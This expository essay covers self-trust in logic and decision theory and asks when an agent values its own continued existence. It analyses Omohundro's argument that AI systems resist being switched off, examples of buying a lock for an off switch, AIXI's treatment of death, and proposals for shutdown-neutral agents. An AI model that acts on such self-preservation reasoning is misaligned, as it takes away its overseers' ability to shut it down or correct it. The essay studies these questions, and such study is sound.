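# Self-trust, self-reference and the value an agent places on its own continued existence

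## What does it mean for an agent to trust its own reasoning?

Self-trust, in logic, epistemology and decision theory, is an agent's confidence that its own reasoning leads to true beliefs or good actions. An agent is anything that holds beliefs, has a goal and chooses what to do, whether a person or a chess program. Self-trust matters in practice because almost every plan leaves part of the work to the planner's future self. Someone who puts off a decision until tomorrow is relying on the judgement they will have then, and so is someone who wants to stay alive to finish a project, though with more at stake. Between 1931 and 1955, Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Martin Löb proved theorems about what a formal system can express and prove about itself. These theorems limit how far a perfectly logical reasoner can establish that its own conclusions are reliable.

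### A task with two registers

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) concerns agents that can rewrite their own programs. In a small task adapted from the paper, a machine has two registers, each holding a whole number, and the agent's goal is to make the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. The agent earns $20 if it succeeds, earns nothing if it leaves the registers untouched, and loses $1,000 for any other result.

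At the start the agent has not worked out which numbers fit. It can switch itself off, in which case the registers stay untouched for good. Or it can stay on and leave the task to its later self, which will have had time to think and may then write a pair of numbers or leave the registers alone. (The answer is 2 and 6, in either order. The sum is easy so that a reader can check it; the agent simply hasn't done it yet.)

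In most of decision theory, the agent should maximise expected utility. It gives every possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how much it wants that outcome. For each available action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Let dollars stand for utilities, and suppose the agent is 99% confident that a certain pair is right. If writing the pair gains $20 when it is right and loses $1,000 when it is wrong, the expected utility of writing it is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.80. This beats the $0 for doing nothing, so the agent writes the pair. At 95% confidence the total is 19 − 50 = −31, so the agent writes nothing.

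A proof-based agent, by contrast, writes a pair only when it has a proof, from axioms it accepts, that the pair meets the goal. For 2 and 6, the proof is two short calculations, 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. Without a proof, the agent leaves the registers unchanged, however confident it is that the pair meets the goal.

Requiring proof is a rigid way to reason, and nobody presents it as a model of a sensible person. It appeals to theorists because it turns vague questions about justification into questions with definite answers, since a proof either exists or doesn't. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that research on whether agents keep their own properties over time has mostly dealt with agents that require proof, though they study expected utility maximisers. The idea also has some practical appeal. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues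 that programs able to modify themselves should attach a proof to each modification, so that others can still establish what the whole system will do.

### Theories as models of belief

To study what a proof-based agent can believe about its own proofs, researchers usually model its beliefs as a theory, meaning a set of axioms together with rules of proof. The agent takes the axioms for granted and uses the rules to derive further beliefs. The theorems, which are the statements provable from the axioms, are the conclusions it can reach. *Languages with Self Reference II*, a 1988 paper, interprets a theory's theorems this way.

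Nobody reasons like that. The logician Raymond Smullyan, whose *Forever Undecided* teaches Gödel's results through puzzles about idealised reasoners, admits that a reasoner who believes every logical truth would need something like immortality. But the idealisation only overstates what real reasoners can do, so if even an ideal reasoner cannot reach some belief about itself, the reason is not a lack of time or cleverness.

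According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a formal system must allow a mechanical check of whether a statement is an axiom and whether a sequence of statements is a proof. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers, meets this requirement. It has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction, by which all numbers have a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. From these one can prove that 2 + 6 = 8, as well as general laws such as x + y = y + x.

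A theory of whole numbers can model an agent thinking about itself because, as Gödel discovered, numbers can stand for sentences. If 1 stands for "0" and 3 for "=", the sentence "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 3, 1. Using these numbers as powers of successive primes turns the sequence into a single number, 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270, and factorising 270 gives the sentence back. Many other codes would work as well, provided that the translation is mechanical in both directions. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, so it gets a number too. The claim that one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another is then a claim of arithmetic, like the claim that one number divides another.

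This yields the provability predicate, Prov(φ), a formula of arithmetic that holds when some number codes a proof of the sentence φ in the given theory. For example, Prov(2 + 6 = 8) is true when the theory is PA. The predicate has an asymmetry that causes many problems later. If PA proves φ, it also proves Prov(φ), because the proof can be written out and checked in a finite number of steps. But if φ has no proof, PA may be unable to prove that, because a search for a proof may never end.

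A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An agent that believes both "the first register holds 2" and "the first register does not hold 2" has an inconsistent theory. In ordinary logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a proof-based agent with an inconsistent theory could prove that 5 and 5 have sum 8 and product 12, write them, and lose $1,000. The standard way to express consistency in arithmetic is ¬Prov(0 = 1), which means that 0 = 1 has no proof. This is enough because a theory that proves any contradiction also proves 0 = 1.

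A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. Suppose a faulty sensor leads the agent to adopt the axiom that the first register holds 5, when it holds 2. The agent's theory can still be consistent, but it is unsound because it proves something false.

Soundness, so described, is a fact about a theory, seen from outside. To ask whether the agent itself believes in it, one needs a way to express it in the agent's own language. The usual way is the soundness schema, also called the reflection principle of the theory, which is the collection of all statements of the form

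Prov(φ) → φ,

An agent that trusts its own reasoning accepts every statement of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". One example is "if there is a proof that 2 × 6 = 12, then 2 × 6 = 12", which adds little because the agent can prove 2 × 6 = 12 anyway. The statements that matter are those where the agent has no proof of φ yet and wants to know whether a proof would guarantee that φ is true.

The schema is an infinite list of sentences. A single sentence, "every provable sentence is true", would be neater, but it requires a truth predicate, which is a formula True(φ) that holds exactly when φ does. For example, True(2 + 6 = 8) holds if and only if 2 + 6 = 8. Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic can do this for all sentences of arithmetic, so logicians often use the list instead.

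### Three attitudes under one name

With these terms in hand, "the agent trusts its own reasoning" turns out to have at least three readings.

For an agent, trusting its own reasoning can mean acting on its conclusions. The proof-based agent that finds the two calculations and writes 2 and 6 trusts itself in this sense. It doesn't need a belief about its own reliability. Its theory could describe only registers, with no way to refer to proofs.

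Trusting its own reasoning can mean that an agent believes that whatever it concludes is true. For a proof-based agent, this amounts to accepting the soundness schema for its own theory. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes trust between proof systems along these lines. System A trusts system B about φ when A proves that if B proves φ, then φ is true. Self-trust is the case where A and B are the same system.

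Self-trust can also mean that the agent does not want to alter or replace its later self. Demski and colleagues define trust this way, as having no preference for modifying the one trusted when given the chance, relative to some range of possible modifications.

An agent can act on each of its conclusions without believing in general that its conclusions are true, and people often do. An author may stake a reputation on every sentence in a book while apologising in the preface for the errors that surely remain. The author lacks the general belief because experience is evidence against it. A logical agent can lack it for a different reason, even if it has never made a mistake.

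Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), describes an agent, M, that acts on every proof it holds but has no general belief that what it can prove is true. M may perform an action once it has proved a certain sentence, A, in a system S. Suppose M learns that another agent, which it knows to reason correctly within S, has found a proof of A. M then knows Prov(A), that A is provable in S, but it cannot infer A from this because it lacks the soundness schema. Apparently the best it can do is get the other agent's proof and check it line by line before acting. M has the same problem when it shows that its own system contains a proof of A, since this also establishes only Prov(A).

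Weaver points out that a designer could get M to act by changing its licence so that knowing Prov(A) is enough. This seems right, but it widens what M will act on without changing what M believes.

A puzzle by Smullyan suggests caution about giving M the missing belief. On a certain island, every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A visitor who knows this and reasons flawlessly meets a native who tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Suppose the visitor also believes that he is never wrong. He reasons, "If the native is a knave, his statement is false, so I will come to believe that he is a knight. But whatever I believe is true, so he would then be a knight, which is a contradiction. Therefore he is a knight." The visitor now believes that the native is a knight, which the native said would never happen. The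 native's statement was therefore false, so he is a knave, and the visitor's belief in his own accuracy has led him into error.

A more modest visitor, who uses the same logic without assuming he is always accurate, can get no further than "I will come to believe that he is a knight." He forms no false belief. If this visitor is in fact always accurate, the native is a knight, but the visitor never finds out. A reasoner can therefore be reliable without believing that he is, and in this case believing it would make him unreliable.

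An agent whose theory contains arithmetic cannot avoid the problem by staying away from such islands, because Gödel's methods produce sentences in that theory that play the same role as the native's statement. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives the general result, known as Löb's theorem, that a consistent system of this strength can prove an instance of its own soundness schema ("if S is provable, then S") only if it can already prove S.

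Whether an agent prefers to leave its later self alone is a separate question from whether it believes that self's conclusions. An agent could be sure that everything its later self concludes will be true and still want to replace it because it will pursue a different goal. An agent can also leave its later self alone while expecting it to make occasional errors. In the register task, a later self that will certainly write a pair, and has a 99% chance of writing the right one, is worth $9.80 in expectation. If the only alternative is switching off, which is worth $0, an expected utility maximiser leaves it running.

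### Trusting what one cannot predict

In the register task, the agent does not know what its later self will write. If the agent knew, it could write the numbers itself and would have little left to entrust to its later self.

The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997 (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu 2001, *Deep Blue*). Its programmers could not have listed its moves beforehand. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, observes that they ran it anyway because they understood how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it was aiming at a win and would pursue one effectively. They could expect it to win without foreseeing how, though their confidence fell well short of proof.

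The Vingean principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, requires an agent to judge a later self, or any successor it builds, by general properties and without predicting particular actions. Demski and colleagues, who credit the principle to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, support it by arguing that no realistic agent can work out its response to every possible situation in one enormous calculation at the start. It has to do new thinking when a situation arises, so its earlier self cannot have the results in advance.

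Even small decisions require an agent to trust its own reasoning. Yudkowsky's example is a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot know in advance what it will think, or there would be no point in thinking. But it must expect to spend the minute trying to win, since it would hardly keep thinking if it expected to try to lose.

In the register example, the principle prevents the agent from simply predicting "my later self will write 2 and 6" and checking that pair. An expected utility maximiser must instead assign a probability to its later self being right about a pair the agent has not seen. A proof-based agent must reason about all pairs at once, using the fact that its later self will write a pair only after proving that it has sum 8 and product 12. The agent would like to conclude that the pair will in fact have this sum and product, but to do so it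 must infer that a sentence is true from the fact that it has been proved, without having checked the proof.

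## Why would an agent value its own continued existence?

Most people have two kinds of reason for wanting to stay alive. They may enjoy living and want more of it. They may also have something to finish, such as a book, and would mind an early death less if someone else could finish it equally well. Philosophers say that survival has final value for a person who wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value for a person who wants it for what it makes possible.

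The value an agent places on its continued existence depends on self-trust only when that value is instrumental. Someone who loves being alive can want another ten years while expecting to make bad decisions in them. But if a novelist expects every further revision to spoil the manuscript, wanting the novel to be good gives them no reason to live long enough to revise it.

Decision theorists usually study agents that value survival only as a means to other goals. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper about a robot that can disable its own off switch, traces the incentive for self-preservation to maximising expected utility rather than to a built-in instinct. A robot can't work on its task while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on.

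### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known version of this argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from the year before, claims that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will protect itself, and illustrates the claim with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The robot takes the actions that are most likely to achieve its goal.
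2. It can predict, at least to some extent, what its actions will lead to.
3. If someone turns it off, it will play no more chess.
4. If it stays on, it will play more chess, and play it well.
5. So it will try to stop anyone from turning it off.

Omohundro's conclusion depends on premise 4, that the later self will pursue the present goal competently, but he doesn't state it. If the robot expected to spend the rest of its existence playing draughts, it would lose nothing by being switched off. Omohundro mainly defends the claim that the later self will have the same goal, rather than the claim that it will be competent.

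Omohundro argues that an agent judges any change to its goal by the goal it has now. Suppose an arsonist could turn a book-loving agent into one that wants to burn books. The agent's later self would destroy the books it now wants to protect, so the agent has a strong reason to resist. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals, and let its rivals know, to deter them from attacking.

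Competence is easy to overlook in the chess example. The robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) has the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players. A robot that is off wins no games, and even a hopeless player can't do worse than that. In the register task, an agent can do worse than one that is off, because writing a wrong pair is far worse than writing nothing.

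Omohundro comes closest to stating the tacit premise when he discusses copies. A system can protect its goal by making copies of itself, after which losing any one of them matters less. He nevertheless expects each copy to want to preserve itself, because it will be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others' commitment. Here the wish to survive rests on a comparison between the agent's trust in its later self and its trust in whoever would carry on without it. (If the copies are exact and know it, it's hard to see what would justify the extra certainty.)

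### What survival is worth

That comparison can be written as a formula:

instrumental value of survival = EU(continue) − EU(stop)

EU(continue) is the expected utility of the agent continuing to run, and EU(stop) is the expected utility of it stopping now. The agent calculates both with its present utility function and beliefs. If EU(continue) is greater, the agent has a reason to survive, and the difference is the most expected utility it should give up to do so. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* is right that arguments like Omohundro's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Here, promoting a goal means raising its expected utility.

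How much confidence an agent needs for its survival to be worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the register task, if the later self is sure to write a pair, survival is worth $9.80 at 99% confidence. At 95% it is worth −$31, so the agent should switch itself off.

EU(stop) can be nonzero because the world goes on without the agent. Suppose a colleague is sure to write 2 and 6 if the agent stops. Stopping is then worth $20, and even at 99% confidence the value of survival is $9.80 − $20 = −$10.20. The agent serves its own goal better by stopping and letting the colleague write.

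The value of continuing can also be negative because the later self has the wrong goal. The book-loving agent would rather stop than continue as a book-burner, even a highly competent one. An agent that values running for its own sake would add that value to EU(continue). If it valued another day of running at $40, it would stay on at 95% confidence even though it expects to do $31 of harm to its task, because the total is still positive (40 − 31 = $9).

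### Three ways of valuing the future

The formula assumes that the agent evaluates its whole future by its present goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when it doesn't. The paper's model describes an agent by its policy, a rule that selects an action after any history of actions and observations. At each step the agent acts on the world and chooses the policy, or the utility function, it will have at the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

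A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to give itself a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. With γ = 0.9, this gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest possible. In the paper's example, an agent built to play chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function in this way. Everitt and colleagues warn that it then no longer cares about chess and, in the worst case, cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its deluded rewards. Its survival does nothing for its original goal.

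An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if its present policy would choose them, even if it modifies itself in the meantime. So it assigns the same value to leaving its program alone as to overwriting it with a useless one. In the register task, it could destroy the program that would have earned $9.80 and still expect its later self to earn the money.

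A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and it predicts its later actions from the policy it will actually have. It values an action a, taken after a history h, at

Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π′)]

where E means the expected value, h′ is the history one step later, u is the present utility function, and π′ is the policy that the agent will have next. V is the value of letting π′ take over, again as measured by u.

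Everitt and colleagues prove that realistic agents preserve their goals. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function in the situations the agent actually reaches. Suppose today's policy is optimal and the agent is considering a new one that would choose badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so the bad choice lowers the new policy's expected value below that of the current one, and an optimal agent won't adopt it. The policy it does adopt must therefore be optimal tomorrow, and the same reasoning applies to each day after that.

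So the later self is competent because the first self is, which the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and that no modification changes its beliefs about the world. Such an agent can tell exactly how good any later policy is, whereas the Vingean principle concerns agents that have to rely on a later self whose choices they can't work out. "Optimal" also means optimal according to the agent's own beliefs. If those are wrong, the agent can preserve a policy that works badly.

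Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. Their argument is roughly that an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This seems right if rationality only requires agents to serve whatever goals they have at the time. But a realistic agent compares its options before changing its goals, using its current utility function, and abandoning a goal usually scores worse by that function. The dispute is therefore partly about whether rationality requires agents to look ahead in this way.

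### Death as missing probability

So far, EU(stop) has been the value of a world the agent can describe, one where the registers are untouched or a colleague is working. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider an agent whose model of the world contains no description of its own death. The agent is AIXI, a mathematical model of perfect general intelligence that no real computer could run. It considers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

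AIXI acts in steps, and after each action it receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. One would expect the probabilities of all the possible next percepts to add up to 1. In AIXI's models they can add up to less, for technical reasons to do with programs that never produce any further output. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

L = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

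If an action leads to one percept with probability 0.6, to another with probability 0.3 and to no others, the remaining 0.1 is the agent's chance of dying. This interpretation makes sense because AIXI chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

AIXI calculates expected reward by multiplying each possible future reward by its probability and adding up the results. The missing probability, which represents death, adds nothing to the sum, so death counts as zero reward even though nobody has assigned it a value. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has exactly the same value as it would in an environment where dying meant entering a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step.

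Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. It can when death is represented only as the end of rewards, because the amount is then added only while the agent is alive. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an agent with ten steps left can earn 0.3 at each. Ignoring discounting, living is worth 3 and dying immediately is worth 0, so the agent prefers to live. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth 10 × (−0.7) = −7 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. If the designer had included death as an explicit state and subtracted 1 from its reward at each step too, dying would be worth −10 and the agent would still prefer to live.

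Martin and colleagues prove the general result for AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows its true environment from the start. When rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, if some available action has nonzero value. When all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. No agent has better grounds for self-trust, because AIμ and its later selves always choose optimally. AIμ can still prefer to die, because even the best future it can achieve may be worse than death.

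AIXI itself has to learn about its environment, and it tends to become too confident that it will survive. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it lives in a world with a 10% chance of death at each step or in an otherwise identical world with no risk of death. After surviving 10 steps, it should give the dangerous world a probability of about 26%, and after 50 steps about 0.5%, even if that world is the real one. Only its own death could prove the world is dangerous, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls towards zero along the path it actually takes. It may still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it, because it never gets evidence that the action is safe.

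### Preferences between lives of equal length

Martin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that wants to die would pose a safety risk of its own. In 2025 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed designing agents that want neither to live nor to die. Such an agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the course of its existence until it stops. It prefers running until tomorrow and earning $20 to running until tomorrow and earning nothing, but it has no preference between either of these and stopping today.

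Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between stopping today with nothing and running until tomorrow with $5, and still indifferent if the $5 were $6, it would have to be indifferent between $5 and $6 tomorrow. It prefers $6, so lives of different lengths must have no ranking.

When Thornley's agent is uncertain how long it will run, it compares its options separately for each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose the agent in the register task has a 50% chance of stopping today and earning nothing. If it runs until tomorrow, it expects to earn $9.80. For $1 it can buy a lock for its off switch, which raises its chance of running until tomorrow to 90%. An ordinary expected utility maximiser buys the lock, because doing so raises its expected earnings from 0.5 × $9.80 = $4.90 to 0.9 × $9.80 − $1 = $7.82. Thornley's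 agent doesn't buy the lock, because it would be $1 poorer whether it stopped today or ran until tomorrow.

Greater self-trust would not change the agent's decision. If it were certain that its later self would write the right pair, running until tomorrow would earn $20 without the lock and $19 with it. Self-trust still affects other choices. Offered two programs to run tomorrow, one right 99% of the time and the other 95%, the agent prefers the more reliable one, since it would run equally long with either. It might also want to build a successor to finish the task in case it stops today, so an agent can be indifferent to its own survival and still care about what happens afterwards.

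### Would most goals favour survival?

The chess robot has a goal that obviously requires it to keep running, but Omohundro's claim covers almost every powerful system. It resembles what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means, including self-preservation, serve a wide range of goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests this thesis by asking what a rational agent would choose if its desires were selected at random. He finds some biases, including biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's present desires, and keeping more options open for later. Self-preservation is not itself on this list, and the biases can conflict. Replying to readers of a draft, Gallow says he has no idea which would prevail in a particular decision.

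Suppose an agent gets outcome A if it is switched off and either B or C if it stays on, and that its utility for each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If its later self will pick whichever of B and C the agent now prefers, staying on is better unless A has the highest utility of the three. Two thirds of possible agents will therefore want to survive, which is the bias towards keeping options open. If a coin toss will decide between B and C, only half will want to survive.

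Leaving the outcome to chance can also count against survival. Suppose the agent has a third option, which is certain to lead to D, another outcome with a random value. Staying on and letting the coin decide is then best for only 7 in 24 agents (about 29%), while each of the other two options is best for about 35%. The gamble is best less often because its value is the average of two random numbers, which is rarely very high.

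The obvious reply is that people don't choose an agent's goals at random. They build agents to do tasks, and most tasks remain unfinished if the agent stops early. Gallow anticipates this, saying that the place to object is his probability distribution over desires and asking which one his critics would use instead. They could base one on the goals people actually give agents. That might well support the conclusion for those agents, but the conclusion would no longer be about goals in general.

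In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) avoids the problem by arguing only that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play while turned off, then you should try not to be turned off. This makes no claim about how common such goals are. An agent whose goal was to leave the two registers untouched could achieve that goal perfectly by switching itself off.

Even the narrower version needs the tacit premise about the later self. In the example with random utilities, the share of agents that want to survive depends on how the later self will choose. It is two thirds if the later self will follow the agent's present desires, and half if it will toss a coin. If the later self will always pick whichever of B and C the agent now likes less, the agent wants to survive only when A is the worst of the three, which is true for one third of agents.

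## How much must an agent trust its later judgement for survival to be worth having?

Omohundro's argument for self-preservation takes the later self's competence for granted. In the register task one can calculate how much competence survival requires. A right pair earns $20, a wrong pair loses $1,000, and stopping earns nothing. If the later self will certainly write a pair, and p is its chance of writing the right one, continuing is worth

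20p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,020p − 1,000

This is positive only when p is greater than 1,000/1,020, or about 98%, so an agent that gives its later self a 97% chance of success should switch itself off.

The later self might also leave the registers alone, which earns nothing. If it has a chance s of writing the right pair and a chance e of writing a wrong one, continuing is worth 20s − 1,000e dollars, which is positive only if success is more than 50 times as likely as error. A later self that succeeds 30% of the time, errs 0.5% of the time and otherwise does nothing is worth 6 − 5 = $1. One that succeeds 90% of the time and errs 2% of the time is worth 18 − 20 = −$2, despite finding the answer three times as often. The later self must still be right more than about 98% of the time, but now only when it writes something, so the ability that matters most is telling when to leave the registers alone.

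The threshold also depends on the stakes and on what would happen if the agent stopped. Suppose success gains G, failure loses L and stopping is worth nothing. If the later self is sure to act, survival is worth having only if its probability of success is above L/(L + G). With a gain of $20, that threshold is 50% for a loss of $20, 98.04% for a loss of $1,000 and 99.998% for a loss of $1 million. If a colleague would earn $10 in expectation once the agent had stopped, the threshold for the $1,000 loss would rise to 1,010/1,020, or 99.02%.

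### Why more evidence should help

An agent can expect its later self to make good decisions partly because that self will know more. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, choosing after seeing free evidence is never worse in expectation than choosing now. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

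Suppose the agent has forgotten whether the product should be 12 or 15, and thinks the two equally likely. The right pair is 2 and 6 in the first case and 3 and 5 in the second. Writing either pair now has an expected value of 0.5 × $20 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$490, so the agent's best choice is to write nothing and earn $0. But if the agent first reads a note on the desk that gives the correct product, it will write the right pair and earn $20.

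If the note is only 90% reliable, the agent is 90% confident in one pair after reading it, and writing that pair is worth 18 − 100 = −$82. The agent still writes nothing, so reading the note hasn't helped it. It is no worse off either, because it still has every choice it had before.

Good's proof generalises this. Let e stand for a possible result of looking at the evidence, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of action a given that result. An agent that chooses now must pick one action to cover every result, so the best it can get is

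max over a of Σ P(e) · EU(a | e)

An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each result, and gets

Σ P(e) · max over a of EU(a | e)

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first, because after each result the best action is at least as good as the one the agent would have fixed in advance. It is larger if some possible result would lead the agent to a better action.

The second formula assumes a good deal of self-trust. The later self must update by conditionalization, replacing its old probability for each claim with the probability it previously gave that claim conditional on e, and then choose the best action by the agent's present utility function. If the agent expects to read the unreliable note and then write a pair regardless, it should expect reading to cost it $82.

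The evidence must also be free, and looking at it must not change how well the available actions turn out. If an employer pays a bonus for deciding without reading the note, reading it means losing the bonus. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false and examines what the proof presupposes. The theorem holds under its assumptions, but an agent unsure of its later judgement can't use it for reassurance, because good later judgement is one of those assumptions.

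(Standard probability theory also gives every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1, so Good's result doesn't cover an agent that merely hasn't multiplied 2 by 6 yet. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to sentences before proving them, is meant for such agents.)

### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that trust in one's later opinions is a requirement of rationality. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes his reflection principle as

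Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Here Cr₀ is the agent's present credence, or degree of belief, and Cr₁ is its later credence. The agent should be 90% confident of A now, on the supposition that it will later be 90% confident of A. Its present credence should therefore equal the average of its possible later credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. For example, if the agent sees a 70% chance of ending up 99% confident in a pair and a 30% chance of ending up 20% confident, it should be about 75% confident today.

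Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument. Take an agent that thinks there is a 50% chance that it will be 90% confident of A tomorrow but, on the supposition that it will be, is now only 60% confident of A. A bookmaker can offer it three bets:

1. Today the agent sells, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. The sale lapses unless tomorrow's credence is 90%.
2. Today the agent bets 15 cents, at even odds, that tomorrow's credence will be 90%.
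3. Tomorrow, if its credence is 90%, the agent buys the ticket back for 90 cents.

The agent regards each bet as fair when it makes it. If its credence turns out to be 90%, it loses 30 cents on the ticket and wins 15 cents on the second bet. If not, it loses the second bet and makes no others. Either way it ends up 15 cents poorer. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many take vulnerability to one as a sign of incoherent beliefs.

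But following the reflection principle would sometimes be absurd. Briggs collects several examples, including David Christensen's case of a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under the principle, someone who is certain to take LSQ this evening would have to be 99% confident this morning that they can fly. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget tonight's menu, remembering only that you have spaghetti on 10% of evenings. You shouldn't lower your credence that you are having spaghetti tonight to 10% now. *Diachronic Dutch Books* agrees that an agent can violate reflection without being incoherent, though it says that many of Briggs's cases need adjusting.

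Forgetting and taking LSQ both break the principle, but they affect the value of survival differently. Suppose the agent can't write to the registers until tomorrow. If it will forget which pair it has checked, its later self will be unsure and write nothing, so surviving is worth no less than stopping. If it will take a drug that makes it certain that 3 and 5 multiply to 12, its later self will be unable to tell when to hold back and will lose $1,000.

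In Homer's story, Ulysses expected the Sirens' song to ruin his judgement, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. He completely distrusted the self who would hear the song, but he had no reason to prefer death, because the ropes limited what that self could do. An agent expecting to take the drug could likewise lock the registers until the drug wears off. Its survival would then be worth whatever it could earn after recovering.

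Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, replies to such cases with an argument that no longer relies on betting. He describes a weather forecaster who at 6 p.m. announces a 50% chance of rain, although under his own procedures any data that could arrive overnight will bring the morning figure below 20%. The evening forecast is clearly flawed, and van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they might later hold. Read literally, this principle would still require a person who is certain to take LSQ to believe that they can fly. The forecaster example seems persuasive because his opinion changes through his own methods, whereas no one would defend taking LSQ as a method of forming opinions.

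An agent can expect to make mistakes and still satisfy the original principle. Green and Hitchcock, in *Reflections on Reflection* (1994), describe Rational Joe, who sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates what his evidence supports. He expects the two kinds of error to balance, so his present credence equals the average of his possible later ones. Briggs objects that most people know of faults they can't correct in themselves, and would be unwise to imitate Joe.

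### Briggs's repair

Briggs keeps the principle but requires an agent to follow reflection only if it is certain that it will update by conditionalization on true evidence. Assuming also that the agent knows its own credences and will learn exactly one of its possible bodies of evidence, this qualified principle follows from the laws of probability. If the agent will conditionalize, its later credence in A will be 90% only if it learns something given which it already considers A 90% likely. So its current credence in A, on the supposition that its later credence will be 90%, should also be 90%.

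Nobody is certain of their future rationality, so Briggs adds a second principle, Distorted Reflection, under which an agent that is nearly certain to conditionalize should come close to following the original rule. How close it needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent knows that its later self will write a pair with 99% confidence. There is a 5% chance that a drug will have caused this confidence, in which case the pair is wrong. Otherwise the confidence is justified. The agent should now give the later self a 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 94% chance of being right. This is fairly close to 99%, but it makes continuing worth about −$41. Survival is worthwhile here only if the chance of the drug is below about 1%.

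Briggs also explains why the betting argument doesn't show that the person expecting LSQ is incoherent. A bookmaker can make money from that person, who will pay 99 cents this evening for a bet that they can fly, which they consider worthless this morning. But the loss comes from a failing they already foresee, which Briggs calls self-doubt and distinguishes from the incoherence of an agent that violates conditionalization. This seems right, since someone who knows they will be drunk at a casino tonight may lose money there without having contradictory beliefs this morning.

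### Preferring that the later self choose

Reflection has another problem, even when nobody takes drugs or forgets anything. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert modest if it is less than certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. An agent can't satisfy reflection towards an expert that it thinks may be modest. When the agent supposes that the expert has a particular set of opinions, it becomes certain that those are the expert's opinions. A modest expert with those opinions isn't certain of this, so the agent's opinions don't match the expert's.

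Dorst and colleagues suggest that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of one's own. They call this condition Value and compare it to granting a power of attorney. They then look for a direct condition on beliefs that amounts to the same thing, and arrive at total trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | E₁(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

where E is the agent's own expectation and E₁ is the expert's. If the agent learns only that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, its own estimate should be at least t as well. X can be any uncertain number, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the money an action will earn. Unlike reflection, total trust doesn't require the two estimates to be equal.
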